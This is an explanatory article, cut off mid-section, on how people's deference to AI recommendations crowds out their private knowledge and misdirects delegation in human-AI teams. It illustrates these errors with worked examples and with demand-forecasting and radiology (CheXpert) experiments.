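# How deferring to AI recommendations displaces what people know and misdirects work in human-AI teams

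## What are crowding out and mis-delegation?

Crowding out and mis-delegation are two errors that can occur when a person and an AI system work on the same decisions. Crowding out happens when the person knows something useful about a case but gives that knowledge less weight after seeing the AI's answer. Mis-delegation happens when a case goes to the person or the AI, whichever is less likely to get it right. People often know something relevant that the AI doesn't. For example, diagnostic software may have been trained on more scans than any doctor will read in a lifetime, but it has no record of how a particular patient looked on walking into the room.

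The problem of combining human judgement with a machine's is older than modern AI. From the 1950s on, psychologists compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always did better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, put the number of such studies at close to 140, with hardly half a dozen leaning towards the expert. In one, bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a formula was right 82% of the time. But when the expert and the formula use the same data, the comparison shows only which of them combines the data better. It doesn't show how a person would do who also has facts that the formula lacks.

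### Advice and delegation

Most human-AI teams take one of two forms. In the advisory form, the AI recommends an answer for each case and the person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist might read a scan with the software's recommendation on the screen. If the radiologist's final decision differs from the recommendation, it is called an override.

The other form is delegation, in which each case goes to one party, which decides it alone. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) set up a pure version in which volunteers either classified a photograph themselves or passed it to an image classifier, choosing without seeing the classifier's answer. The AI can also delegate cases to the person.

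When an AI gives advice, the person still holds a private fact when the recommendation arrives, but that fact may stop influencing the final decision. When a case is delegated to the AI, whatever the person knows about it never enters the decision, so the result depends on which cases are delegated. According to Fügener and colleagues, delegating well requires that the two parties know different things, and that the delegating party recognises where the differences lie and acts on them. Recognising them depends mostly on metaknowledge, a person's ability to tell which of their own answers are right. Someone with good metaknowledge can keep the cases they are sure of and hand over the rest.

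The two forms overlap in practice, because a person who accepts every recommendation without looking at the cases has effectively delegated them.

### Private knowledge and the broken leg

In a decision made with AI, private knowledge is useful information that the person has and the AI does not use. For example, a doctor may have examined a patient whose records contain only test results. A manager may have met a job candidate, while the screening software uses only the résumé. A shop's buyer may have noticed that a product is trending while the forecasting system still extrapolates from last month's sales. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this "private information", and *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) calls it "unique human knowledge".

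The classic illustration comes from Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book prompted comparisons of experts with formulas. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to leave much trace in past data. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this example into a condition on probabilities. For a medical test, the condition requires both some chance that the AI misses a disease and the doctor catches it, and some chance that the AI reports a disease that is absent and the doctor does not.

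Real broken legs exist. Dawes and colleagues cite a hospital study in which a specialist who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severely ill. (A later version, APACHE-III, went on to beat such judgements about which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital.)

But extra information is not always useful. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, interviewers who had prisoners' case files met the prisoners and rated their prospects on parole. In a one-year follow-up, none of the ratings predicted who would fail on parole; the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a modest correlation of 0.22. Meeting the prisoners did not detectably improve the interviewers' predictions.

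People can also see exceptions to a rule where there are none. In a baseball experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants had to pick the winners of a "most valuable player" award. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse on average than they would have by always following it. Dawes and colleagues add that researchers had studied only a few settings in which people were given a formula and were free to improve on it.

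### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance means following the AI when the person's own judgement would have been better, and under-reliance means rejecting the AI when its answer would have been better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

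Experimenters count these errors in different ways, and a review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), found the measures still fragmented. One common definition counts any acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong unaided. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts only cases where the person was right at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also starts from the person's first answer, and separates people who abandon a correct answer for bad advice from people who keep a wrong answer despite good advice. The narrower definition is the informative one for private knowledge, because a person who was going to be wrong anyway had no correct judgement for the AI to displace.

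When the answer is a number, a finer measure is the weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's, divided by the whole distance between the two estimates. A buyer who first expects to sell 100 coats, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has put a weight of 0.5 on the advice. The weight is 0 if the buyer ignores the forecast and 1 if the buyer adopts it outright. A high weight may be the right response if the buyer knows nothing special about coats. Crowding out occurs only when the forecast reduces the influence of something the buyer did know.

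The usual goal is complementarity, which means the team does better than either the person or the AI would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it as a yes-or-no property, based on whether the team's error is smaller than either party's. This is a stricter standard than helping the person. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use "augmentation" for cases where people decide better with the AI than without it, and "impairment" for cases where they decide worse. They reserve "automation" for situations where the AI should decide alone.

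### An example with 100 cases

An invented example of 100 cases, each with a right and a wrong answer, makes the two errors easier to compare. In 20 cases, the person knows a telling fact that the AI lacks, and gets 19 right while the AI gets 10 right. In the other 80, which are ordinary cases, the AI gets 70 right and the person gets 56 right.

| Arrangement | Right, of the 20 with a private fact | Right, of the 80 ordinary cases | Total |
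|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 19 | 56 | 75 |
| AI alone | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Person keeps the 20, AI takes the 80 | 19 | 70 | 89 |
| Crowding out: person yields to the AI in 15 of the 20 | 12.25 | 70 | 82.25 |
| Mis-delegation: AI gets the 20 and 60 ordinary cases | 10 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

A manager who knew only the totals of 75 and 80 would let the AI decide everything, because it is more accurate overall. The team would then lose the nine additional correct decisions that come from knowing which cases each party handles better. Campagner and colleagues cite a general result that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy cannot, in general, produce complementarity.

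In the crowding-out row, the AI advises and the person decides. The person rightly follows the AI in all the ordinary cases, but also follows it in a random 15 of the 20 cases where they have a private fact. On average, the AI is right in 7.5 of those 15, and the person is right in 4.75 of the other five, where they still act on the private fact. The team gets about 82 cases right in total, more than the person or the AI would alone, so it passes the test for complementarity even though it has lost three quarters of the available gain.

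In the mis-delegation row, the person hands the AI 80 cases, as many as in the best arrangement, but chooses the wrong ones. Checking only the number of cases delegated would not reveal the mistake. All 20 cases with a private fact go to the AI, which loses nine correct decisions. The person keeps 20 ordinary cases and gets 14 right, where the AI would have got 17.5. The team gets 76.5 right in total, fewer than the AI would alone.

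Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a way of separating these losses. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the cases perfectly. The gap between that figure and the best achievable result is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. Whatever gap remains between the ideal decision-maker and the real person is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (They measure how often people follow the AI only among cases where the two answers differ. Counting over all cases, as here, is a simplification.)

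The method separates the two errors in the example. In the crowding-out row, the person follows the AI in 95 cases. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it in 95 could at best keep five of the 20, so the whole loss of 6.75 is reliance loss. In the mis-delegation row, the person follows the AI in the right number of cases, so the whole loss of 12.5 is discrimination loss. Telling people to trust the AI less might help in the first situation. It would not fix the error in the second, and people who responded by keeping even more ordinary cases would do worse.

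The same paper points out that the usual definitions can produce a contradiction. When a team does better than the person but worse than the AI, researchers tend to conclude that the person followed the AI too little. Yet when they look at individual errors, they often find that most of the damage came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. The mis-delegating team fits this pattern. Its score of 76.5 falls between the person's 75 and the AI's 80, which suggests that the person should have deferred more, but nine of the 12.5 lost decisions were cases where the person knew better and the AI decided.

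Hindsight can also make reliance on the AI look excessive. Even under the best arrangement, the AI is wrong in ten of the ordinary cases. If the person's errors in ordinary cases are unrelated to the AI's, the person would have answered about seven of those ten correctly. Counting afterward would give seven instances of over-reliance, although nobody could have known at the time which seven of the person's answers to keep. A fair test of over-reliance has to use the odds at the time of the decision.

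### What private knowledge is worth

The example also shows how to put a figure on private knowledge. Its value is the best result achievable with both sources, minus the best result achievable with the AI alone:

value of private knowledge = best(person and AI) − best(AI alone)

Here that is 89 − 80, or nine correct decisions per hundred. The 89 assumes that the team can only choose between the two answers and knows only which group a case belongs to. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the general form in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, where "best" means the expected payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the information in question. On their account, a low value can mean that the information has little to do with the outcome, as with the parole interviews, or that the AI's answers already reflect it.

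The value can never fall below zero, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless fact. So when adding a person lowers a team's score below the AI's own, the cause is how the team used what the person knew, or the person's errors elsewhere. Amin and colleagues instead calculate what the person gains from the AI. In the example, the AI's information is worth 14 decisions to the person (89 − 75), from which they would subtract a "behavioral penalty" for using it imperfectly. In the crowding-out row, the penalty is 6.75, which leaves an actual improvement of 7.25 over working alone.

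Private knowledge can remain just as useful when the AI improves. If engineers raised the AI's score on the ordinary cases from 70 to 78, the AI alone would reach 88 and the best arrangement 97, so the difference would still be nine. If someone instead entered the private fact into the AI's data, and the AI then got 18 of the 20 right, the difference would shrink to one. Dawes and colleagues recommended adding such information, urging clinicians to include the variables they believed in and test whether they helped the model.

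### The causal claim

Crowding out and mis-delegation are separate in the example, but both can occur in a single case. When a doctor drops a sound diagnosis because the software disagrees, the software has in effect decided a case that the doctor was more likely to get right. But the two errors don't have to occur together. A person might follow the AI too readily in general, yet still rely on their own judgment when they know something the AI doesn't. Another person might not trust the AI too much, but send it the wrong cases because of poor metaknowledge. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether one error causes the other. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, introduce their hiring experiment with a claim from earlier work that over-reliance on the AI can crowd out what only the person knows, and that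 this leads to mis-delegation and worse results.

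## Why do people give the AI the same weight whether or not they know more?

Even if a person trusts the AI about the right amount on average, a habit of compromising between their own judgment and the AI's is enough to make their private knowledge lose its influence. For example, a shop's buyer makes a forecast, sees the AI's and settles somewhere between the two. The buyer then does much the same for the next product, whether or not they know something about it that the AI doesn't.

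In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit naive advice weighting. They model it as a weighted average:

final estimate = w × AI's estimate + (1 − w) × own first estimate

Here w is the weight a person puts on advice. It can differ between people, but each person uses the same w for every case, regardless of what they know about it. Balakrishnan and colleagues suppose only that people are biased towards this rule, not that they follow it exactly.

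### One weight for two products

In their experiments, participants predicted demand for products. Demand depended on two numbers, one public and one private:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature

Participants had both numbers. The algorithm used only the public one, so its estimate omitted the last term.

Suppose a product has a public feature of 50 and a private feature of 100. Demand is 131 + 80 + 75 = 286, and the algorithm's estimate is 211. If a participant's first estimate is 276, it is 10 too low. With w = 0.5, the participant's final estimate is halfway between 276 and 211, at 243.5, which is 42.5 too low.

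Now suppose the private feature is 4, which adds only 3 to demand. Demand is 214, so the algorithm's 211 is nearly right. If the participant's first estimate is again 10 too low, at 204, averaging it with the algorithm's figure gives 207.5. The error falls from 10 to 6.5, but the participant could have cut it to 3 by adopting the algorithm's figure.

The weight of 0.5 was therefore too high for one product and too low for the other. Choosing a different constant weight only shifts the error between them:

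| Weight on the AI (w) | Final error, private feature 100 | Final error, private feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 29.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 75 | 3 |

A manager who noticed the large errors in the middle column might tell staff to trust the AI less. If they obeyed, their estimates for products like the second one would get worse.

### What averaging does to a private fact

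To see where the private knowledge goes, imagine a participant whose first estimate is exactly right. Both estimates then contain 131 + 1.6 × public feature, so any average of the two contains it in full. Only the participant's estimate contains the private term, and averaging multiplies that term by 1 − w:

final estimate = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + (1 − w) × 0.75 × private feature

With w = 0.5, the participant acts as if each unit of the private feature were worth 0.375 instead of 0.75. The weight on advice is exactly the fraction of the private feature's influence that the advice crowds out.

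*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the same point about weighted averages of forecasts in general. In its model, an average gives the right weight to information the forecasters share, but too little to information only one of them has. This happens because the weight on a forecast applies equally to its shared and private parts, so nobody can raise the weight on one without raising it on the other. Deliberately putting too much weight on the shared part can even be worthwhile if it gives the private part enough additional weight.

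Averaging does work well when people have much the same information. The classic case is a country fair in 1906, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. They were all looking at the same animal, so their guesses differed largely through random error, which tends to cancel out in an average. But if people know different things, an average usually ends up too close to what someone with no information would have guessed. (Forgetting that two estimates share evidence is a separate mistake, correlation neglect, which Amin and colleagues also model.)

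### How much the weight should vary

For both products, demand lies outside the interval between the two estimates, so no weight between 0 and 1 gives the right answer. The estimates for the first product are 211 and 276, and demand is 286. For the second they are 204 and 211, and demand is 214. The participant would need a weight of −0.15 for the first product, which means moving away from the AI's estimate, and 1.43 for the second, which means moving past it.

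Nobody could choose those weights in advance, since they depend on the participant's own error. It is fairer to ask what someone would do who knew only how large the errors tend to be. Suppose the participant's first estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The algorithm's estimate is too low by b, which is 0.75 × private feature. The weight that minimises the expected squared error is then

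w = 10² / (10² + b²)

This comes to about 0.02 when the private feature is 100 and 0.92 when it is 4. So even without hindsight, the participant should nearly ignore the algorithm for one product and nearly copy it for the other.

If someone had to give the algorithm the same weight for both products, and the two were equally common, the best weight would be about 0.03, because large misses make up most of the squared error. But that would waste almost all of the algorithm's help on the second product, where the typical error would be about 9.7, compared with 2.9 for someone who could vary the weight.

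Starting from the algorithm's estimate and adding what the private feature is worth works better than any weighting. A participant who knew the value was 0.75 would get both products exactly right. One who thought it was 0.6 would be off by 15 on the first product and by 0.6 on the second. This method also keeps people's random errors in handling the public data out of the result, which is why *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* favours asking people for an adjustment instead of a forecast.

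### Measuring the weight on advice

Most measurements of the weight on advice come from a design that psychologists call the judge–advisor system, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes as one of the most common in research on advice. A participant (the "judge") estimates an unknown quantity, receives an estimate from a person, a group or an algorithm, and may then revise their own. The weight on advice is how far the judge moves toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice.

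The weight a person gives the AI can't be measured without their first estimate. A final answer close to the AI's could come from someone who started far away and moved most of the distance, or from someone who started close and hardly moved. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the weight is high for the first person and low for the second.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the measured weight can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. In the demand example, the advice and the first estimate for the second product are only 7 apart, so changing the final answer by one unit changes the measured weight by 0.14. For the first product, where they are 65 apart, the same change alters it by only 0.015. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

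Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 can come from good reasoning rather than noise. A participant who sees the algorithm's estimate of 211, remembers that the private feature adds 3, and answers 214 has a weight of 1.43. A researcher who capped weights at 1 would record this participant as having simply copied the algorithm.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose using regression to estimate how final judgements vary with first estimates and advice over many judgements. This avoids dividing by a small number and still allows each person an individual weight. With this method, they again found that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person.

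A weight can also be read as a belief about relative accuracy. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a person who puts weight w on the AI treats its estimate as w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own, where precision is the inverse of the variance. At a weight of 0.5, they treat the two estimates as equally precise, and at 0.8, they treat the AI's as four times as precise. A person with a constant weight therefore acts as if the AI's relative precision never changed. In the demand example, the ratio of the AI's precision to the person's should be about 1/56 for the first product and about 11 for the second.

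### What the experiments found

In Study 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues recruited participants online to predict demand for 20 products with access to the algorithm's predictions. As expected, participants stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and not close enough when it wasn't. This bias increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The experimenters did not tell participants in Study 1 what the algorithm ignored, so a participant who saw a high private feature could reasonably have assumed that the algorithm had already counted it. Still, this uncertainty is a poor reason to use a constant weight. If a participant thinks there is an even chance that the algorithm uses the private feature, the earlier calculation gives best weights of about 0.03 for the first product and 0.96 for the second, so the weights should vary about as much as before. But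 this assumes that the participant has wondered what the algorithm uses and has some idea of what the feature is worth.

Study 2 tested whether it helps to tell people which features the algorithm uses, which Balakrishnan and colleagues call feature transparency. A comparison group got a description of the algorithm's training data instead. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box, meaning that participants could not see how it turned features into predictions. Since the comparison group also learned about the algorithm, the benefit probably didn't come from just having more background on it. Participants needed to know what the algorithm was missing to know when to depart from its answer.

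People use a constant weight partly because they don't know what the AI's estimate contains. In a third experiment, which is in the published paper but not the 2022 draft, the experimenters tried to get participants to stop weighting altogether and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information. This reduced prediction error by 34%, which suggests that the habit of combining two finished answers itself causes some of the error.

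A later paper by the same group, *Warnings and Endorsements*, found a similar bias without relying on a hidden feature. It studied outliers, cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where the AI's predictions may be badly wrong. People should adjust the predictions more on outliers than on ordinary cases, but participants in an online experiment who saw a mixture of the two adjusted them by amounts that were too similar. Their final predictions were on average 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers.

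That comparison is helpful because it separates two explanations. If people simply trusted AI too much, participants who saw nothing but outliers should have struggled as well. Instead, the extra error came from mixing the two kinds of case, so the difficulty seems to lie in telling them apart or in changing course from one to the next. (The percentages look much larger than those in Study 1, but they measure distance from the best possible prediction, whereas Study 1 measured prediction error.)

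In a second experiment, the same paper tested messages that told people whether a case was unusual or ordinary. Warnings about unusual feature values brought participants 35% closer to the best prediction on average, and endorsements of ordinary cases brought them 28% closer. Using both brought them 49% closer. The messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. But a system can only warn about values it records. Meehl's man with the broken leg would trigger no warning, because his recorded values would all be ordinary. Feature transparency could still help there, since an observer who knew which variables the formula used would see that the leg was not among them.

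### How constant the weight really is

Older research on advice suggests that the weight people give it varies somewhat. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews earlier studies and finds that in all of them, people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. In one of these studies, from 2011, people were less likely to move more than halfway towards more distant advice.

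Discounting distant advice would help in the demand example. The estimates are 65 apart when the private feature is important and 7 apart when it isn't, so a participant who did this would keep more of the private fact in their final estimate. But distance is an unreliable guide, because a first estimate can be far from the AI's either when the person knows something the AI doesn't or when they have made a mistake with the public data. If they have made a mistake, they should move most of the way to the AI's estimate.

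The weight given to advice also varies between people. In a conference poster, Rebholz (2023) reports that experts gave advice significantly less weight than laypeople did. Laypeople gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, while experts made no distinction. These differences are compatible with naive advice weighting, which describes how one person treats different cases. An expert who gave all advice little weight would keep most of their private knowledge but get little help with ordinary cases, rather like the baseball fans who did worse because they ignored a good rule.

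The size of the loss outside the laboratory is harder to judge. The demand task was abstract and had one private feature, which participants received as a number. A buyer who hears that a coat is trending has to work out whether the AI's data already reflect the trend and how many extra coats to order. That is harder than the experimental task, although the buyer may have years of experience. The gap of 20% to 61% is good evidence that the bias exists, but it can't be applied to a real shop.

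Real forecasting models would also differ from the algorithm in the worked example, which leaves out the private term. A model fitted to past sales would include the average effect of the missing feature in its constant. Its forecasts would then be too low for products with a high value of the private feature and too high for products with a low one. Someone who knew that a product was not trending would therefore also have private knowledge that gave them a reason to lower the forecast.

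Many decisions made with AI have no numerical answer. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses can't settle halfway, and *Advice taking when the stakes are high* notes that measuring advice use on a continuous scale requires numerical estimates. For these decisions, the nearest equivalent of a constant weight is to follow the AI equally often in every kind of case. In the earlier example of 100 cases, a person who took the AI's answer in a random half of the 20 cases with a private fact and a random half of the 80 ordinary ones would get 77.5 right on average. That is better than the 75 they would get alone, but worse than the AI's 80 and the 89 they would get by following the AI only in the ordinary cases.

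## What goes wrong when the person and the AI share evidence?

Someone who averages their own estimate with the AI's gives the shared evidence its proper weight and the private evidence too little. People who judge how likely something is can instead treat the AI's answer as fresh evidence when it rests partly on evidence they have already used. The private evidence then keeps its full weight, but the shared evidence counts twice and can outweigh it. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann documented it in experiments on how people form beliefs.

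### Counting one X-ray twice

Suppose a doctor starts out thinking that a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy, which means odds of 1. The X-ray has a shadow that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so the doctor multiplies the odds by 3. The patient's history points the other way. It is four times as common in healthy people, so the doctor divides by 4:

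1 × 3 × ¼ = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 are a probability of 43%, so the doctor leans towards health. (Multiplying is correct only if the X-ray and the history are independent, meaning that among ill patients, and among healthy ones, the X-ray is no guide to the history.)

An AI that has seen only the same X-ray then reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease. If the doctor has already read the X-ray correctly, this adds no information, so the odds should stay at 0.75. But a doctor who treats the AI's answer as new evidence multiplies by 3 again and gets odds of 2.25, a probability of 69%. The doctor has abandoned a sound judgement by counting the X-ray twice and the history only once.

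Trusting the AI less doesn't necessarily prevent this. Giving evidence a weight of w means raising its odds to the power w, so the doctor ends up at 0.75 × 3^w:

| Weight on the AI's evidence | Final odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct here) | 0.75 | 43% |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |

(This is not the weight on advice from the last section.)

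Even if the doctor gives the AI's recommendation only half weight, the diagnosis still changes. Someone who compared this weight of 0.5 with the weight of 1 that independent evidence deserves would conclude that the doctor was underusing the AI. So a person can seem too sceptical of the AI and still let it override their private knowledge.

Double counting doesn't always change the decision. If the history had favoured disease by 4 to 1, the correct odds would have been 12 to 1, and counting the X-ray twice would have given 36 to 1. The doctor would be overconfident but would make the same diagnosis. Double counting can change the diagnosis only when the private fact contradicts the shared evidence, which is also when the private fact could have made a difference.

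The AI may read the X-ray better than the doctor does. Suppose it detects everything the doctor noticed and more, and reports odds of 6 to 1. The doctor should then replace their own reading with the AI's, which gives 6 × ¼ = 1.5, and change the diagnosis after all. Multiplying the existing 0.75 by the AI's 6 would give 4.5, which counts the shared evidence twice. The new evidence is only the factor of 2 between the two readings. To find that factor, the doctor has to remember how they judged the X-ray on its own, which they may not be able to do if they have formed a single overall impression of the patient.

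### An experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake among 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed real patients from past hospital records. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The experimenters independently varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

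The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability that the patient had each condition. It used only the X-ray, so the X-ray was shared evidence and the clinical history was private knowledge.

The experiment had three designs because no single one could answer every question:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each combination of information, and never saw a patient twice.
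- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The second and third designs show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. They read every case with the patient's history, and a condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

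Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's predictions with the judgements of radiologists who had seen the patient's history scored 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add.

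How the AI compares with radiologists depends on the panel that sets the standard. When the experimenters used the participants' own consensus as the standard, the AI beat only 43% of them. That standard favours the participants, but the finding that the AI is better than most radiologists is still less secure than the 78% suggests.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdicts on average. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve accuracy, although the radiologists plainly used them, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's on average. They also took slightly longer per patient with the AI than without it.

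The average hides gains and losses that roughly cancel. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped. When its probability was in the middle of the range, radiologists did worse with the prediction than without it. Results also differed by how sure the radiologists had been on their own. The AI helped those who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. (Some of this last pattern could appear without any AI, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The split by the AI's own probability doesn't have this problem.)

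If the AI's predictions crowded out the clinical history, the history should have helped radiologists less when they could also see the predictions. It helped almost as much. The improvement was 0.009 without the AI and 0.008 with it, on a scale where the average error was about 0.22. The experiment therefore gives no direct sign that the AI crowded out the history on average, but the margin of error on that difference is wide enough that the AI could have eliminated the whole benefit.

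The harm in the middle of the range is more informative, because underweighting the AI can't produce it. Someone who correctly judges what the AI adds but adjusts too little still moves in the right direction, so any decision they change is one an ideal decision-maker would also have changed. To lose accuracy across a whole range of predictions, people must make another error, such as adjusting too far or in the wrong direction.

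### Estimating the weights

To identify the error, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds, without the AI, that the patient has the condition. The AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. The weight b measures how heavily the radiologist counts the AI's evidence, and d measures how heavily they count their own odds. The paper defines automation bias as b greater than d, meaning the radiologist overweights the AI relative to their own judgment, and automation neglect as b less than d.

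For an ideal decision-maker, both weights are 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the prediction adds to what they already know. In the X-ray example, the prediction adds nothing, so the correct factor is 1. A doctor who ignores the overlap uses a factor of 3 instead. The equation therefore separates how much weight people give the AI's evidence from whether they have measured that evidence correctly.

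The version that fitted best was one in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Statistical tests clearly rejected the versions in which they allowed for the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own odds, so radiologists underweighted the AI and counted the X-ray twice. With those weights, the doctor in the example would finish at

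0.75^0.88 × 3^0.26 ≈ 1.03

which is just over even. About a quarter of full weight is barely enough to overturn the diagnosis.

The low weight on the AI is less certain than the double counting. The estimate of that weight treats the radiologists' stated probabilities as literal, and people often use such scales loosely. When the experimenters replaced each unaided probability with the actual frequency of the condition among cases rated that way, the weights came out at 0.60 and 0.64, which implies almost no automation neglect. The version with double counting still fitted much better than the others, though all fitted worse than before. With these weights, the doctor would reach odds of about 1.6.

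The comparison is also fairly coarse, because it considers only whether radiologists ignore the overlap completely or allow for it fully. A model in which they allow for some of it might fit the data as well or better.

A further check supports double counting all the same. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided judgements by what ignoring the overlap would do to each:

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of judgements | Observed change in error with the AI |
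|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Accuracy improved in the first group and fell in the third, as expected from double counting. In the third group, an ideal decision-maker would have cut the error by 0.085 using the same predictions. Weighted by each group's share, the three changes add up to about +0.002, which is why the average shows almost no effect.

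The radiologists knew from the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to study 50 sample predictions and pass a comprehension test before they began. In the demand experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, telling people which features an algorithm used reduced their errors considerably. It may have helped here too, but there was no group without that information for comparison. The radiologists still double counted. Someone who knows that the AI has seen the same X-ray must still work out how much of its answer they have already taken into account.

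### Who should read which X-ray

If seeing some AI predictions makes radiologists less accurate, a hospital might do better by not showing those predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's predicted probability to calculate whether each case was best assigned to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI's costs nothing, and they varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

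For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists take on more cases, up to 51%. In most of those, they should work without seeing the AI's prediction.

This split follows from the earlier results, which leave few cases where both the radiologist and the AI should be involved. When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, seeing its prediction helps radiologists but doesn't save them time, and the AI does better still alone. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its prediction.

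The result depends on how people combine the evidence. Radiologists who combined it perfectly would never do worse with the AI's prediction than without it, and they would handle a growing share of cases with the AI's help as the cost of a missed diagnosis rose. Even at $10,000 per missed diagnosis, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a perfect radiologist would only agree with it and leaving the radiologist out would save time.

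The exact shares don't apply to a hospital today. CheXpert is seven years old. A system that could also read the notes and test results would turn some of the radiologists' private knowledge into shared evidence. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist looks for many in the same image. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI might also read them differently.

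### How much overlap is too much?

In the X-ray example, the AI had no information that the doctor lacked. Usually the AI has some, and it helps only if the benefit of that information outweighs the harm from double counting the evidence they share. Amin and colleagues analyzed this tradeoff in a theoretical model, published in February 2026 without data of its own. The model starts from the subtraction used earlier for the 100 cases, the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better alone. Both can also rise together, since people may misuse an AI more badly when its information is more valuable.

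To see what moves each term, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a collection of small cues, such as a shadow on an X-ray or a line in a patient's notes. The person has some of the cues and the AI has some. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

overlap = cues they both have / cues the AI has

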